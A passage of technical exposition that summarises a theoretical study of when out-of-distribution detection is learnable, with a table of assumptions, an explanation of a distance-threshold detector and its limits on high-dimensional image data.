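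A detector trained only on in-distribution data needs some assumption about the outliers. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, work out which assumptions are enough. In their setting, the learner knows a collection of possible pairs of distributions, one for in-distribution inputs and one for outliers, but receives samples only from the first distribution of the true pair. Detection is learnable if some method can bring its error arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value for every pair in the collection. It is uniformly learnable if, for each target accuracy, one sample size is enough for all the pairs.

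| Assumption | Learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| The familiar and OoD regions don't overlap | Not in general | No |
| The regions are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| The regions don't overlap, and one of the two distributions has a sufficiently smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
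| The regions don't overlap, and the familiar region is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
| As in the previous row, and the familiar distribution has a density | Yes | No |

The first row is the most surprising, because the boundary between two regions can't be fully determined from a finite sample even when the regions never overlap. Any finite sample leaves gaps between its points, and both new familiar inputs and outliers may fall in them. A detector that accepts inputs in the gaps risks accepting outliers, and one that rejects them risks rejecting most new familiar inputs. Which choice is right can't be determined from the sample, since it is consistent with both possibilities. This applies to disagreement between posterior samples as it does to any other score, because the posterior depends only on the prior and the same training data.

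If the regions are more than τ apart, the gaps matter less. Garov and Chaudhuri's procedure accepts an input only if no pair consistent with the sample would make it an outlier. Here, it accepts everything within τ of a training point and rejects the rest. It never accepts an outlier, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar inputs as the training points fill their region.

The rule resembles a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, with τ acting as the length scale. Both treat distance from the training data as the sign of an outlier, and both may need an impractical amount of data in high dimensions. Splitting the range of each of 784 pixels in two divides the space of images into about 10²³⁶ cells. Real images occupy only a tiny part of that space, but D'Angelo and Henning's 1,000 digits didn't cover even the part that digits occupy well enough. Some outliers were closer to the training images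 than some test digits were, so no value of τ would have separated the outliers from the digits. More digits might have filled the gaps, if digits and outliers really do occupy separate regions of pixel space.
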